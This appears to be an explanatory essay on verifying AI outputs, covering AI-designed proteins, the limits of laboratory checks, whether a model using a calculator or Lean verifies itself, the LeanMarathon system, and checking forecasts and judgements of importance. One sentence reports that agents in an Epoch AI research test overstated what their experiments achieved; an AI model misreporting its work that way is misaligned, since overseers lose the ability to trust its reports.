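In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI describes how its general-purpose models reasoned and wrote code to design new proteins, each meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised biology models helped GPT-6.2 supply sequences and choose candidates.

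The designs went beyond known proteins, and laboratory tests showed which ones worked. About eight in nine failed, but this success rate can still be very useful because a random protein would hardly ever bind to a given target. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 26 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, even if the models can't predict which.

A protein that binds in a laboratory test may still fail in a living cell or be unsafe as a drug. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes physical verification as slow, partial and in need of interpretation. For a new battery material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and measures stability only indirectly, while trying to make the material can take months.

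Measurements can mislead too. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed to have confirmed an effect predicted by general relativity. The effect is real, but Cornelio and colleagues note that his measurements were flawed. Scientists can also reject a correct measurement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before he won a Nobel Prize for it.

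### Does a model that uses a tool verify itself?

Suppose a model answers that 17 × 24 is 408, checks this with a calculator, gets 408 again and accepts its answer. The calculator produced the evidence, but the model chose the check, typed in the numbers and compared the results.

One reason to assess the model and its tools as a whole system is that users receive the system's output, not the model's first draft. If a calculator catches a wrong answer before the user sees it, it doesn't matter to the user which component caught it. Sutton's verification principle also concerns an AI system, and he credited AlphaProof with true discovery even though it relies on a proof checker. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers should assess the whole workflow, including its tools and any human help.

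In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system around the rule that no agent judges its own output. Four kinds of AI agent plan, review, prove and repair a formal version of a research paper, and a fixed program decides whether to accept each change. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers, while a commercial single-agent system failed on both papers. The two systems differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule helped.

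The best reason to count only the model when assessing self-verification is that a tool can make even a hopeless model look reliable. If Lean's kernel is sound, a program that typed random symbols into Lean would almost never prove a theorem and would never prove a false one. Its perfect record would be due to Lean, not to any ability to judge its own work. A model's record with Lean is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges answers that Lean can't check.

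The model can also make mistakes before and after the check. If it types 17 × 42 into the calculator instead of 17 × 24, it gets 714 and may reject its correct answer of 408. After the check, it may misreport the result, as the agents in Epoch AI's research test did when they overstated what their experiments had achieved.

An answer that passes a suitable external check is grounded, whether a person or a model ran the check. We should therefore include the tools a system actually uses when we test whether its outputs are grounded, but remove them when we test whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

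Even a system with a proof assistant may depend on a model's judgement. In LeanMarathon, a language model decides whether the formal theorem matches the one people specified. If it misses a difference, the rest of the system can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Claims with no quick external check

Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 until 2040, and even then a single outcome is little evidence of whether the stated probability was right. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts about next month can be scored soon, but a model that predicts next month well may not predict 2040 well. Testing the model on past events is even quicker, but the outcomes may be in its training data.

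Testing a claim about a rare event takes a great deal of evidence. Suppose a model estimates that a valve fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 uses would still have a 90% chance of showing no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, engineers would need about 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure. They can run that test on a valve, but not on a disaster predicted to happen once in 10,000 years. They can instead calculate the disaster's risk from the failure rates of individual parts, but the result may be far too low if one event, such as a flood, can disable several parts at once.

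Judgements of importance are harder to check because people may not agree on what counts as right. Jiang and colleagues note that a proof assistant can't check whether a theorem is new or significant. Bisht and colleagues give the example of choosing what to improve in a battery material. A laboratory can measure how well the material conducts ions, but the measurement doesn't settle whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture or recycling.

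Counting papers or citations can be misleading. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers that found scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics scientists studied by almost 5%. Citations measure how much other researchers have used a result, but they can't measure the value of a question that nobody has studied.
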